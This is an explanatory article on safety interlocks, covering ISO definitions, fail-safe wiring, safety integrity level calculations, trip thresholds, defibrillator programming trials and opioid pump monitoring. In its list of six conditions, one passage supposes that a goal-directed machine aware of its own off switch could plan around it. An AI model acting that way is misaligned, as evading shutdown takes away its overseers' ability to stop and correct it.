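# Safety interlocks, from on/off switches to life-critical software

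## What a safety interlock does, and when an on/off one is enough

A safety interlock is a device or program that prevents an action unless set conditions hold. For example, a microwave oven will not heat with its door open, and a lift will not open its doors between floors. Factories, hospitals and aircraft all rely on interlocks. The simplest have only two states, permitted and stopped, and are valuable largely because an engineer can check them almost completely. Two states are not enough for machines that cannot safely stop where they are, hazards that do not show up in any one signal, or systems that may behave differently because somebody can switch them off. Engineers build more complex safeguards for these cases, but the added complexity creates more ways to fail.

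### The basic terms

Much of the vocabulary comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2010), its general standard on machine design, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and harm as physical injury or damage to health. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. The standard assumes that an unprotected hazard will sooner or later hurt someone, so a designer should try to remove it by changing the machine itself. Interlocks belong with the guards and protective devices that deal with the hazards the designer could not reasonably remove. The standard is being revised, and DIN's *Safety of machinery* (2026), the German standards body's entry for the new draft, gave the public until 14 September 2026 to comment.

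ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the standard on interlocks, deals mainly with guards, such as covers and gates. The dangerous function cannot run while the guard is open, and opening the guard while the machine is running triggers a stop command. Closing the guard normally allows the machine to be started but does not start it. Otherwise, a gate that swung shut behind a maintenance worker could start the machine with the worker inside.

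An override lets a person or a separate system take control away from the automation. It responds to a command, whereas an interlock responds to a condition such as an open door or a high temperature. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, describes lift doors that open only at a floor (an interlock) and controls that let firefighters take over the lift (an override). An interlock works when nobody is watching, while an override covers situations the designer did not foresee, provided that someone notices in time.

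An emergency stop is an override with a single command. Under ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the standard on emergency stops, a single human action must trigger it, and it must override every other function in every operating mode. It stays in force until someone resets it by hand, and the reset must not restart the machine. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) lists palm buttons, wires, ropes, bars, handles and pedals as the forms it can take. ISO also requires that nobody should have to consider the consequences before using it, and forbids designers from using it in place of guards and other safeguards.

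"Kill switch" is a looser term, usually for a control that cuts a machine's power or ends a program outright. An emergency stop can instead slow the machine at a chosen rate or take it through a set shutdown sequence, as long as the person who pressed it doesn't have to do anything more.

Both controls are meant to bring the system to a safe state, in which it no longer threatens harm and can remain. A design is fail-safe if its likely faults also lead to a safe state. ISO calls the opposite a failure to danger, meaning any malfunction in the machine or its power supply that increases the risk.

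### From sensor to bolt

A safety function is one complete chain of sensing, deciding and acting against one hazard. The self-cleaning oven has a short one, which keeps the door shut above 600°F (about 315°C), the limit Shneiderman gives. A sensor measures the temperature inside the oven. The logic compares the reading with the limit and outputs either "locked" or "free". An actuator, the part that does the physical work, moves or holds a bolt in the door.

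The interlock on an aircraft's thrust reversers, which direct engine thrust forwards to slow the plane after landing, has the same structure. The sensor is a strain gauge in the landing gear, the logic checks whether the gear is carrying the aircraft's weight, and the output allows or blocks the reversers. The gauge measures load as a proxy for whether the plane is on the ground. All three parts have to work, because even correct logic can produce the wrong output if the gauge is stuck.

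How an interlock is wired determines what happens when part of its circuit fails. On a mixer with a hinged lid, for example, current flows through a switch on the lid to the coil of a relay, an electrically operated switch. The coil holds the motor's contacts together against a spring. When someone lifts the lid, the switch opens and the current stops, so the spring parts the contacts and the motor loses power. The motor also stops if a wire breaks, a terminal comes loose, a fuse blows or the coil's supply fails while the lid is shut, because the circuit is designed to let the motor run only while current flows through the coil.

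The reverse design sends current only when the mixer should stop. It works equally well on a test bench, but if its wire breaks, the mixer keeps running when someone lifts the lid, and the first sign of the fault may be an injury.

De-energising does not protect against every fault. If the switch contacts weld together, or a short circuit bypasses the switch, the motor runs with the lid up. ISO's interlock standard describes a remedy for welded contacts called direct opening action, in which the moving guard forces the contacts apart through rigid parts rather than a spring. "Fail-safe" therefore means safe against particular faults. The more harm a failure could cause, the rarer the remaining faults must be, and engineers express this requirement as a safety integrity level from 1 to 4.

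The safe position is not always "off", either. According to the trade magazine Drives and Controls, a guard lock meant to protect people must stay locked when the power fails. An oven is still hot and a heavy blade is still turning after a power cut. A lock that holds without power could also trap somebody inside a large machine, so the ISO standard provides for escape releases.

### Mechanical, electrical and software interlocks

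Mechanical interlocks work by shape and movement. In a trapped-key system for an electric kiln, one key fits both the power switch and the door. The key comes out of the switch only when the power is off, and it stays trapped in the door lock until someone shuts the door. As long as only one key exists, the power can't be on while the door is open. A spare key removes this protection, so ISO counts uncontrolled spare and master keys among the foreseeable ways to bypass an interlock.

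Electrical interlocks, like the one on the mixer, use switches, sensors and relays. Some switches need contact with a part on the guard, while others detect a magnet or a radio tag nearby. ISO grades the codes that such parts can carry, up to a high level with more than 1,000 variations. A coded tag makes it harder to activate the switch with another object while the guard is open.

Software interlocks put the condition in a program. Shneiderman treats range checking, in which a program accepts only permissible inputs and outputs, as a general form of the interlock. Unlike a bolt, a program can also keep a history. He describes pain pumps that let patients give themselves medication by squeezing a trigger. A lockout prevents another dose for 6 to 10 minutes. A 6-minute lockout alone would still allow ten doses an hour, so a second limit caps the total over 1 to 4 hours. The drawback of such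 conditions is that they are harder to inspect than a key.

### Six conditions for an on/off interlock

A two-state interlock is enough when six conditions hold together. The later sections take up what engineers do when each of them fails.

1. The hazard shows in a signal that an instrument can measure. Temperature and door position are easy. An ignition interlock that tests the driver's breath can keep a drunk driver from starting a car, but it does nothing about a driver who is sober and exhausted.

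2. "Off" is safe, and the machine can reach it from every state. ISO's rule that nobody should have to weigh the effects of an emergency stop makes sense only on this condition. If stopping is sometimes the more dangerous choice, someone or something has to judge when.

3. There is time to stop. The delays of the sensor, the logic and the actuator add to the time the machine takes to run down, and the total must be shorter than the time the harm takes to arrive. Suppose that a hand moves at 2 metres a second and the whole sequence takes 0.3 seconds. The hand travels 0.6 metres, so the opening must be at least that far from the blade. If the blade coasts for 10 seconds the same sum gives 20 metres, which no workshop could use. The designer then adds a lock that holds the guard shut until the blade is still.

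4. The stop path is independent of what it stops. Goldfain, Drews and colleagues (2018), in *AutoRally*, describe a self-driving model truck, one-fifth of full size, that weighs about 22 kg and can reach 90 km/h. Its throttle signal passes through a relay that an operator controls by radio. If the radio signal fails or the truck loses power, the relay opens and disconnects the throttle signal. This link bypasses the onboard computer, so a crash of the driving software cannot block it. The truck also accepts a software stop message, which lets one button halt every truck in radio range. That message, however, goes through a program on the same computer that does the driving, and nobody can count on a frozen computer to act on it. Goldfain and colleagues acknowledge that the truck has no true emergency stop, one that disconnects power from the actuators, because the equipment would not fit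 the truck's limits on size, cost and power.

5. Stopping ends the harmful effects. A pain pump's lockout can prevent the next dose, but it cannot take the last one out of the patient's blood. A program that has sent a payment or deleted a file leaves the result behind when it stops.

6. The machine does not change its behaviour because it can be stopped. A mixer runs the same with or without a switch on its lid. In a workshop it is people who adapt. ISO calls it "defeat" when someone disables or bypasses an interlock in a foreseeable way, and its examples of handy materials include screws, coins, adhesive tape and string. The condition becomes a question about the machine itself when the machine plans its actions towards a goal and has information about its own off switch. Such a system could, in principle, plan around the switch.

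### A table saw and an airliner

A table saw with an interlocked blade guard meets all six conditions. A switch can detect whether the guard is in place, and it errs on the side of caution because it responds to a raised guard before a hand touches the blade. Turning the motor off is safe whatever the saw was doing, since the wood stays on the table and a still blade cuts nobody. Time is the hardest condition to meet because the blade coasts, so the saw needs either a quick brake or a lock that keeps the guard closed until the blade stops. Independence is easier because a plain saw has no computer and nothing in the motor can hold the power switch closed. Stopping the blade ends the cutting, and adding the switch doesn't change how the motor runs.

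An on/off interlock is not enough for an airliner in flight, because shutting down the engines would not make it safe. The aircraft would become a glider, but its height and speed, which are the hazard, would remain. The nearest safe state is on a runway that may be hours away, and the aircraft has to keep flying until it lands. ISO's emergency-stop standard exempts machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk, and an aircraft at cruising height fits that description.

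An airliner comes closer to meeting the other three conditions. Many of its hazards show up in measurable signals, such as airspeed and altitude, though a signal is only as reliable as its source. Shneiderman notes that the automation involved in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes depended on a single angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle at which the wing meets the air. Pilots can have an independent way to disconnect an autopilot, but someone must then fly the plane. The crew's ability to switch off parts of a conventional airliner does not change how the airliner behaves.

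But the same aircraft's thrust-reverser interlock is a plain on/off device, and it works well. The plane flies normally with its reversers blocked, so "off" is safe for that function in the air. The six conditions therefore apply to each function separately, and a machine that fails them as a whole may have many parts that pass. At touchdown, "off" is no longer safe for the reversers. A pilot on a short runway needs them at once to slow the plane, and if the gauge in the landing gear reads too low, the interlock will block them.

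## How the stakes set the reliability an interlock must have

No interlock works every time, so its designers must decide how often it may fail. They start from the rate of accidents that people will tolerate, which engineering alone cannot determine. Thomas (2017), in *Safety-Critical Systems*, calls "how safe is safe enough" a social question. British law, for example, requires anyone who creates a risk at work to keep reducing it until the next improvement would cost grossly more than the harm it prevents. Thomas quotes the regulator's examples of the extremes, in which £1 million is plainly too much to spend to save five workers from bruised knees but plainly worth spending to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people.

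The more severe an injury is, the less often people will tolerate it, so they accept fewer deaths than bruises. Exposure and the chance of escape affect how often a dangerous event hurts someone. Pipe bursts in a room that is occupied a tenth of the time will injure people about a tenth as often as bursts in a room that is always occupied, and less often still if people have warning and a way out. The interlock has to reduce the accident rate from what it would be without the interlock to what people will tolerate.

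### Safety integrity levels

The general standard for electrical and electronic safety functions is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It sorts the required reliability into four safety integrity levels, each ten times stricter than the one below. For a function that rarely has to act, engineers measure reliability by the probability that it fails when needed, called the probability of failure on demand (PFD). For one in frequent or continuous use, they use the number of dangerous failures per hour.

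| Level | Rare use: average probability of failure on demand | Continuous use: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10^-2 to 10^-1 | 10^-6 to 10^-5 |
| SIL 2 | 10^-3 to 10^-2 | 10^-7 to 10^-6 |
| SIL 3 | 10^-4 to 10^-3 | 10^-8 to 10^-7 |
| SIL 4 | 10^-5 to 10^-4 | 10^-9 to 10^-8 |

"Rare" means no more than about one demand a year. An emergency shutdown valve in a chemical plant usually qualifies. A mixer's lid switch does not, because people open the lid many times a day, and a car's braking software does not either. The figures in the two columns are similar once the hourly rates are converted to yearly ones. A year has 8,760 hours, or roughly 10^4, so a SIL 3 function in continuous use fails dangerously about once in 1,000 to 10,000 years.

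A SIL applies to a whole safety function rather than to any one part of it. A manufacturer can sell a sensor as suitable for a SIL 3 function, but the function will not reach SIL 3 if the valve at the other end sticks too often.

### The risk graph

One common way to choose the level is the risk graph, a decision tree that leads into a grid of grades. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Extension to Chapter 2. SIL Allocation and Allocation Methods*, trace it to a German standard and note that engineers first used it for machinery. The analyst starts with one hazardous event and makes four judgements:

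- Consequence, from C_A to C_D. In an example for the process industry, C_A is a minor injury and C_D is more than one expected death.
- Exposure. F_A means that people are in the danger zone less than 10% of the time, and F_B means more.
- Avoidance. P_A applies if people would get a warning and have the means and time to escape, and P_B applies otherwise.
- Frequency of the event without the new safety function. W1 is less than once in ten years, W2 is up to once a year, and W3 is up to ten times a year.

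The first three judgements lead to one of six rows, and the fourth picks a column. Each step towards a worse row raises the grade by one, and each step towards rarer events lowers it by one. The worst row therefore gives SIL 3 for the rarest events and SIL 4 for the middle column. For the most frequent events, it gives the letter "b" instead of a SIL, which means a single safety function will not be enough. Minor injuries from rare events need no safety function.

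The ready-made grid rests on somebody else's idea of tolerable risk, so a company should calibrate it. Lundteigen and Rausand give the formula:

required PFD = tolerable accident rate / (F × P × W)

Here F is the fraction of time people are exposed, P is the probability that they fail to escape, and W is the number of hazardous events a year. In their example, the tolerable rate for the worst consequence is 10^-6 a year, people are always present and cannot escape (F = P = 1), and W is 0.1. The formula gives 10^-5, at the edge of SIL 4, and they mark the cell "b", where the ready-made grid has a 4. If people were present a tenth of the time and failed to escape in 30% of cases, the formula would give 0.00033, which is SIL 3.

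These two factors can lower the requirement by a grade or more, and the analyst often has to guess them. *An improved risk graph approach for determination of safety integrity levels (SILs)*, a paper from the consultancy Primatech, notes that the single choice between P_A and P_B combines five considerations, including how fast the event develops and how easily people would recognise the danger. Lundteigen and Rausand also report that, when the values are multiplied out, an event on a high row can turn out to be less severe than one on a lower row. The graph is a reasonable way to sort dozens of functions quickly, but a borderline result deserves a proper calculation.

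A common alternative, layers of protection analysis, starts by crediting the safeguards that already exist. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a rotor that could overspeed and break its casing. After allowing for alarms, restricted access and other layers, they estimate 0.0021 fatal events a year, while the tolerable rate is 0.00001. A new safety function must therefore fail on no more than about 0.5% of demands, which is SIL 2. The analyst may credit a layer only if it is independent of the initiating event, so an alarm that depends on the failed speed controller, for instance, gets no credit.

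### A worked example

Suppose that the pressure in a vessel rises dangerously 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years, after all other safeguards have done their work. Each time, an accident will follow unless a shutdown function closes the feed valve. The operator and the regulator will tolerate 2 accidents in 100,000 years. The permitted probability of failure on demand is then

0.00002 / 0.1 = 0.0002

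This falls in the SIL 3 band. The function may fail on one demand in 5,000.

Now suppose that the function has a single channel, meaning one sensor, one logic unit and one valve with nothing to back them up. Some of its faults are both dangerous and invisible. A valve that has seized in the open position looks exactly like a healthy valve until somebody tries to close it. Let λ be the rate of such faults for the whole chain, and T the time between full tests. Just after a test the probability that the channel is broken is close to zero. It then grows almost in a straight line, reaching about λT just before the next test, so the average is

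average PFD ≈ λT/2

*Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, sets out when this shortcut holds. Demands must be rare, both in absolute terms and compared with tests. Repairs must be quick, and the resulting probability must be small.

If λ is 10^-6 an hour, the function develops about one hidden dangerous fault in 114 years. With yearly tests, T is 8,760 hours and the average PFD is 0.0044, which is only SIL 2 and 22 times the target of 0.0002. With monthly tests, T is about 730 hours and the average PFD falls to 0.00037. That is in the SIL 3 band, but it would still permit nearly twice the tolerable number of accidents. Because the function would meet a specification of "SIL 3" alone, the engineer has to write down the figure of 0.0002 as well as the grade.

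To meet the target with this channel, staff would have to test it every 400 hours, or about every 17 days. Each full test might require stopping the plant, and gives somebody another chance to leave a valve in the wrong position. Partial tests are less disruptive, but they reveal only some faults. In HSE's illustration, a valve has 0.016 dangerous failures a year and gets a full test every four years, which gives an average PFD of 0.032. Moving the valve part of the way every three months lowers that to 0.015. Even hourly partial tests would lower it only to 0.014, because the faults they miss stay hidden for up to four years.

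The remaining choices are parts with about 1/22 of the fault rate, a process that produces fewer demands, or a second channel, which brings its own problems. These calculations also assume that the test finds every dangerous fault, which HSE lists among the usual assumptions in a PFD calculation. A test done dishonestly or carelessly can make a poor function look excellent on paper.

### Grades for cars, aircraft and medical devices

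Other industries have their own schemes. The car standard ISO 26262 resembles the risk graph, but uses the driver's ability to control the vehicle in place of people's ability to escape. Engineers score severity from 1 to 3, exposure from 1 to 4 and controllability from 1 to 3. The maximum on all three gives automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) D, and each point less lowers the result by one grade. A steering failure at motorway speed gets a D if hardly any driver could correct it, and a C if most could.

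Aviation grades software by the worst effect its failure could have on the flight. The usual guidance, DO-178C, sets objectives for each grade, called a design assurance level. The medical software standard IEC 62304 similarly classifies software by the injury its failure could cause.

| Grade | When it applies | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Car, QM | Little risk | Ordinary quality management |
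| Car, ASIL A and B | Lower combined scores | Derive safety requirements from the hazard, trace them into the design, and test that every statement runs; B also calls for tests of every branch |
| Car, ASIL C | One point below the maximum | Add an independent safety assessment and keep dangerous random hardware failures below 10^-7 an hour |
| Car, ASIL D | Maximum scores | Tighten the hardware limit to 10^-8 an hour, test each condition separately, and use assessors outside the project's chain of command |
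| Aircraft, level E | No effect on safety | No DO-178C objectives |
| Aircraft, level D | Minor effect | Meet 26 objectives, including tests against the main requirements |
| Aircraft, level C | Major loss of safety margin | Meet 62 objectives and run every statement in tests |
| Aircraft, level B | Hazardous, possibly with a few deaths | Meet 69 objectives and test both outcomes of every decision |
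| Aircraft, level A | Catastrophic | Meet 71 objectives and show that each condition can change the outcome by itself |
| Medical, class A | No injury possible | Plan the work, write requirements, test the finished system and control its release |
| Medical, class B | Non-serious injury possible | Add an architectural design, and verify the separate units and their integration |
| Medical, class C | Death or serious injury possible | Add a detailed design for each unit and stricter checks on it |

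The letter grades mean different things in different industries. "A" is the strictest grade for aircraft but the most lenient safety grade for cars and medical devices.

An oven's heater should run only if the door is shut and the temperature is below a limit, but a programmer has typed "or" instead of "and". Two tests, one with both conditions true and one with both false, satisfy the coverage rule for level B because they run every statement and produce both outcomes. The program passes both. Level A also requires tests in which only one condition changes. In one of these, the door is open and the temperature is low, and the heater comes on, which reveals the mistake.

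Aviation combines these rules with a numerical target for the aircraft's systems. US and European regulators want catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable", which their guidance has long put at about 10^-9 per flight hour. In one derivation cited by Thomas, a fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about 10^7 hours. If each aircraft has 10 systems with 10 potentially catastrophic failures each, and none of these should happen in the life of the fleet, each failure can have a rate of at most roughly 10^-9 an hour. The assumptions are dated, as some aircraft types now number in the thousands, but the figure remains in use. The US Federal Aviation Administration's current circular, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), presents its methods as an acceptable way to show compliance, but not the only one.

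The medical standard is more cautious about software. Developers must assume that the software will fail, with a probability of 1, and classify it by the consequences. They may lower the class if something outside the software, such as a hardware limit on the dose, makes the remaining risk acceptable. A simple independent interlock can therefore exempt a large program from the strictest requirements, provided the interlock is reliable enough to control the risk.

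### Higher stakes and more complex behaviour

Shneiderman classifies systems more broadly, using three tiers and no probabilities. Recommender systems, which suggest films or products, usually make minor mistakes, although malicious users can exploit these systems to spread hate or influence elections. Consequential applications, such as medical, legal, environmental and financial systems, can do serious damage, but people may have time to question a recommendation or undo the result. For example, after trading programs caused losses of billions of dollars within minutes, market managers could often use good logs to repair the damage. Life-critical systems, such as pacemakers, aircraft and self-driving cars, may have to act quickly, and their mistakes may be irreversible.

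These tiers consider time and reversibility as well as severity. Both matter for interlocks because an action that people can undo later needs less protection. However, the tiers are too coarse to specify individual functions. An airliner's reading lights are not life-critical even though the airliner is, and a financial system may contain one command that could irreversibly ruin thousands of people.

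Stakes and complexity are separate, so a simple switch does not necessarily belong in the lowest tier, or an elaborate safeguard in the highest. Higher stakes call for a lower probability of failure and stronger evidence that the interlock achieves it, while more complex behaviour makes the safe limit harder to determine.

A pressure vessel that could kill fifty people may need a safety function rated SIL 3, with better parts and frequent tests, but that function still follows a simple rule, which is to close the valve above a certain pressure. A single bad suggestion from a recommender system rarely matters much, yet nobody can write a complete rule that separates harmful suggestions from harmless ones. A self-driving car in city traffic has high stakes, and nobody can write a complete rule for when it is safe.

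The remedies differ too. A more elaborate pressure rule would do nothing for a valve that sticks, and could make the function worse. In a single channel every part must work, so the fault rates add up. Ten extra components that each contribute 10^-7 hidden dangerous faults an hour would double the λ of the worked example and double its probability of failure. Extra parts are worth adding if they reveal faults in other parts, or if the simple rule misses dangerous situations. When the rule misses dangerous situations, making the parts more reliable will not help, because the interlock will still enforce the wrong limit.

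### Objections to numerical grades

For valves and relays, the numbers come from records of how often such parts fail, but even these numbers can seem more precise than they are. Abrahamsen and Røed (2010), in *A semi-quantitative approach for verification of Safety Integrity Level requirements*, argue that the background knowledge behind a probability often contains uncertainty that the number doesn't show. Two functions may both have a calculated PFD of 0.0005, one based on decades of data on the same valve in the same plant and the other on an expert's guess about a new design. Both get the same grade, but the second figure is much more likely to be wrong.

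The objections are stronger for software. Standards require stricter working methods for higher grades, but Thomas finds no evidence that these methods reduce failures by the factors of 10, 100 or 1,000 that separate the bands. He also mentions an evaluation of aircraft software that found no discernible difference in defects between level A programs and lower ones. This is only one evaluation, and it counted defects rather than dangerous failures, but it still casts some doubt on the stricter methods. Testing cannot establish the lowest failure rates either, because 99% confidence in a rate of 10^-9 an hour would take 4.6 billion hours without a failure. Thomas concludes that nobody can validly demonstrate a software failure rate below 10^-4 an hour, so software cannot be shown to meet any of the four SILs for continuous use.

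Some engineers go further and say that software has no failure probability at all, because the same input always triggers the same bug. Thomas rejects this, even though he is a critic of numerical grades. The situations a program encounters arise partly at random, so its failures do too. The defenders of numerical grades have the better argument on this point, although a probability can exist even if nobody can measure it.

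Defenders can also reply that a software grade was never meant as a measured failure rate. DO-178C's levels set how much checking the developer must do, and the standard gives no guidance on predicting reliability from the way developers worked, because the available methods did not inspire confidence. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 remains in force, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date of the next. According to IEC's entry for the draft, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), the new edition clarifies the difference between the SIL that a function requires and the "systematic capability" that its components achieve, a grade for how well their development guards against design faults. This reply answers the charge of false precision, but it does not show whether the extra work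 at the higher grades adds enough safety to justify its cost.

The best argument for the present system is its record. Thomas acknowledges that safety-critical software is widely used and that accident rates seem acceptable. He asks whether the targets are stricter than necessary, or whether the conditions that would trigger most of the remaining faults have not yet occurred. Accident rates alone can't answer this, because pilots, mechanical backups and other safeguards can stop a software failure from causing an accident.

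Setting more modest reliability targets for software avoids much of the dispute. The software in the main protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor had to meet a PFD of only 10^-3, which engineers could feasibly demonstrate by statistical testing. Nuclear regulators from several countries advise extreme caution about any claim below 10^-4 for a single software-based system. Some railway signalling projects, by contrast, reportedly require 10^-12 failures an hour, which Thomas considers far beyond what any valid argument about software could support. If a hazard needs more reliability than one program can demonstrate, the designer has to add protection outside that program.

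## False stops, missed hazards and the choice of when to trip

A safety integrity level (SIL) limits how often an interlock may fail to act on a hazard, but not how often it may make a false stop by tripping when there is no hazard. A shutdown valve that closed every day for no reason could still meet SIL 3. A false stop on a mixer wastes a few minutes, but a defibrillator that shocks a harmless heart rhythm hurts the patient, and a car that brakes hard for a plastic bag can cause a crash behind it. Designers can often make one kind of error rarer only by accepting more of the other, so they have to decide how much evidence of a hazard is enough to trip the interlock.

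### The threshold for tripping

Let p be the probability that the hazard is real, given everything the sensors show. Let H be the harm that a justified stop prevents and C the harm that a false stop does, measured on the same scale. If the system trips, the expected harm from a false stop is (1 − p)C. If it does not trip, the expected harm from the hazard is pH. Tripping is the better choice when

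(1 − p)C < pH

Adding pC to both sides gives C < p(C + H), so the system should trip when

p > C/(C + H)

If a false stop does no harm, the threshold for tripping is zero, so any suspicion of a hazard justifies a trip. A false stop on a table saw does almost no harm. If a justified stop prevents 99 times as much harm as a false stop causes, the system should trip once the probability of a hazard passes 1%. If the two harms are equal, the threshold is 50%, and if a false stop causes nine times as much harm as a justified stop prevents, it is 90%.

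H includes only the harm that the stop prevents. A stop that comes too late prevents little, and so does one that interrupts a problem that was about to end on its own. In both cases H is small and the threshold is high, however alarming the sensor reading looks.

The formula also assumes that the system must decide now. Often it can wait for a few more readings, which helps if false signals tend to disappear and the hazard develops slowly enough for a later stop to work.

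### Why most trips can be false

Suppose a hazard arises once in 10,000 hours, and the interlock detects 99% of hazards and gives one false alarm in 1,000 hours. Over 10,000 hours it will trip about ten times on false alarms and about once for a real hazard. The probability that a trip is justified is 0.99/10.99, or about 9%.

The interlock can still be a good one. By the formula, tripping at 9% is right if a justified stop prevents more than about ten times the harm that a false stop causes, as it easily does on a saw.

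Better detection would hardly change the ratio, because even a sensor that caught every hazard would produce ten false stops for each justified one. Reducing false alarms to one in 10,000 hours would lower the ratio to about one to one. Making the machine safer raises the ratio. If engineers reduce the hazard to once in 100,000 hours but keep the original sensor, there will be about a hundred false stops for each justified one, and the people who work with the machine will have more reason to distrust or disable the interlock.

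Suppose the designer can loosen the limit, which cuts false alarms to one per 10,000 hours but lowers detection to 90%. Over 10,000 hours, the expected harm is 10C + 0.01H with the strict limit and C + 0.1H with the loose one. The strict limit is therefore better only if H is more than 100 times C. The right limit depends on how much harm a false stop does, as well as on the quality of the sensor.

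### Implantable defibrillators

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) monitors the heartbeat and treats dangerous fast rhythms with a burst of rapid pulses, called antitachycardia pacing, or a shock. Its trip starts a treatment rather than stopping a machine, but it involves the same choice of when to trip.

The main signal is heart rate, which does not separate the dangerous rhythms from the others. In ventricular fibrillation, the heart's lower chambers quiver and pump almost no blood, and the patient will die within minutes without treatment. Ventricular tachycardia also starts in the lower chambers, but some episodes end on their own. Fast rhythms can also come from the upper chambers, and if the device treats one of these as ventricular, doctors call the treatment "inappropriate therapy".

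The MADIT-RIT trial tested whether ICDs were tripping too readily. Moss, Schuger, Beck and colleagues published it in 2012 as *Reduction in Inappropriate Therapy and Mortality through ICD Programming*. They randomly assigned 1,500 patients to three ways of programming the device. All the patients were at risk of a dangerous heart rhythm and had received the ICD as a precaution rather than after surviving one.

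| Programming | When the device starts treatment |
|---|---|
| Conventional | After 2.5 seconds at 170–199 beats a minute, or 1 second at 200 or more |
| High-rate | After 2.5 seconds at 200 or more; no treatment below 200 |
| Delayed | After 60 seconds at 170–199, 12 seconds at 200–249, or 2.5 seconds at 250 or more |

The high-rate group had a higher limit, and the delayed group's programming gave the heart more time to recover. Over an average follow-up of 1.4 years, the rate of first inappropriate therapies was 79% lower in the high-rate group and 76% lower in the delayed group than with conventional programming.

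The rate of death from all causes was also lower, by 55% in the high-rate group (95% confidence interval 15% to 76%) and by 44% in the delayed group. The interval for the delayed group ran from 70% lower to 2% higher, so chance could explain that result.

All three groups had defibrillators and differed in when the devices acted, so the trip rule alone may have changed how many patients lived. It is less clear why fewer patients died. The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012), a summary for doctors, calls the results "hypothesis generating". It raises the possibility that antitachycardia pacing is itself harmful, whereas earlier research had concentrated on the damage from shocks.

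The trial also found fewer "appropriate" therapies, those for true ventricular rhythms, and no increase in adverse outcomes. The American College of Cardiology takes this as a sign that many of the slower tachycardias end by themselves. In the formula, this means doctors had overestimated H. *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions?*, a reappraisal of wearable defibrillators, points out more generally that ending an arrhythmia successfully does not prove that the patient would otherwise have died. A device's count of appropriate therapies is therefore a poor measure of the lives it has saved.

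Other trials support the result on unnecessary treatment. *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions?* also covers PREPARE, in which 9% of patients with less aggressive programming received a shock in the first year, against 17% of the comparison group, and did not faint from arrhythmias more often. *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* describes ADVANCE III, which compared two detection times. One group's devices required 18 of 24 intervals between heartbeats to be fast, and the other's required 30 of 40, which takes at least 3.6 seconds longer at 200 beats a minute. The longer wait produced fewer inappropriate shocks and no increase in fainting.

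In *AHA*, a news report on MADIT-RIT, Stuart quotes an editorial in which the cardiologist Bruce Wilkoff advised "waiting for certainty of detection before implementing therapy". He accepted that devices would then miss some important arrhythmias. Taken literally, certainty is too high a standard for a rhythm that kills within minutes, and the trial did not require it. Even the delayed group's devices acted after 2.5 seconds at the fastest rates, where fibrillation is most likely and waiting is most dangerous. Stuart also notes that Boston Scientific, which makes defibrillators, funded the trial.

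### Painkiller pumps

Opioids such as morphine relieve pain after surgery but can slow or stop a patient's breathing. A pump that gives too little leaves the patient in pain, and one that gives too much can kill. The simplest of several designs Shneiderman compares is a drip that delivers a fixed amount at regular times. It has no interlock, so it continues at the same rate whether the patient is in severe pain or has stopped breathing.

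A patient-controlled analgesia pump delivers a dose when the patient presses a button, subject to a lockout and a dose cap. The button is also an informal safeguard, because a patient who is too drowsy to press it gets no more doses. That protection is lost if a relative presses the button. The lockout and cap are easy to check, but they do not adjust to how well the patient is breathing.

In *Fatal patient controlled analgesia PCA opioid induced respiratory depression*, Fazio and Firestone discuss a patient who was awake and taking part in his care until 2:45 in the morning. At 4:05, staff found him unresponsive. They resuscitated him, but he had two more arrests, and tests the next day confirmed brain death.

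A third design adds sensors and stops the doses when breathing or blood oxygen crosses a limit. Its main difficulty is that mild breathing problems are common after surgery and dangerous ones are rare. In *Research and clinical implications of emerging evidence*, Weingarten, Deljou and Sprung (2024) estimate that a third to a half of patients on general wards have episodes that end by themselves, while about 1 in 1,000 has a severe one. In one study of 1,335 patients, monitors recorded episodes in 614, but the readings were hidden from staff, who had recognised the problem in only seven. Most of those episodes were probably harmless, although the patients who had them stayed in hospital longer.

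Hospitals took one common alarm limit, 90% oxygen saturation, from operating theatres. *A critical assessment of monitoring practices, patient deterioration, and alarm fatigue* explains that the limit works there because an airway can fail suddenly and an expert is standing beside the patient. On general wards, the same limit set off large numbers of alarms, partly because patients moved about and many briefly stopped breathing in their sleep.

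Weingarten and colleagues describe an analysis of recordings from 6,130 ward patients. An instant alarm at 88% would have sounded 148 times per patient per day. Lowering the limit to 80% and adding a 15-second delay cut this to 2.5. If each patient spends one day on the monitor and one in 1,000 has a severe episode, the first setting gives about 148,000 alarms per severe episode and the second about 2,500.

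The lower limit could miss patients who need help, but results from one hospital are encouraging. The hospital monitored all its surgical patients with an 80% limit and a 30-second delay. Emergency rescues fell from 3.4 to 1.2 per 1,000 discharges, and transfers to intensive care fell from 5.6 to 2.9 per 1,000 patient-days. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes over the same period could have contributed. According to *Vital sign monitoring with continuous pulse oximetry and wireless clinical notification*, staff still received 4.1 alerts per patient per day and considered half of them a nuisance, such as those from a probe that had come off.

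What the trip does matters as much as the limit that triggers it. Pausing the pump for a few minutes can be worthwhile even if only one alarm in 2,500 is real, because the pause causes at most a little pain. Calling a nurse 2,500 times does far more harm, because it takes the nurse away from other patients and makes the next alarm easier to ignore. But a patient who has already had too much of the drug still needs the nurse, so a sensible design can pause the pump early and call for help later.

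*A preliminary assessment of vital-signs-integrated patient-assisted intravenous opioid analgesia* (Sng, Tan and colleagues, 2020) tested a pump that works roughly as follows. It averages oxygen saturation and heart rate over 15-second periods and starts with a lockout of 7 minutes. The pump pauses if a reading crosses a limit or if a whole period passes without a reading, so a disconnected sensor counts as a possible hazard. If the readings recover by the end of the pause, the pump restarts with a longer lockout; otherwise, it sounds an alarm. Critically abnormal readings trigger an emergency stop, after which a nurse or doctor has to examine the patient and restart the pump by hand.

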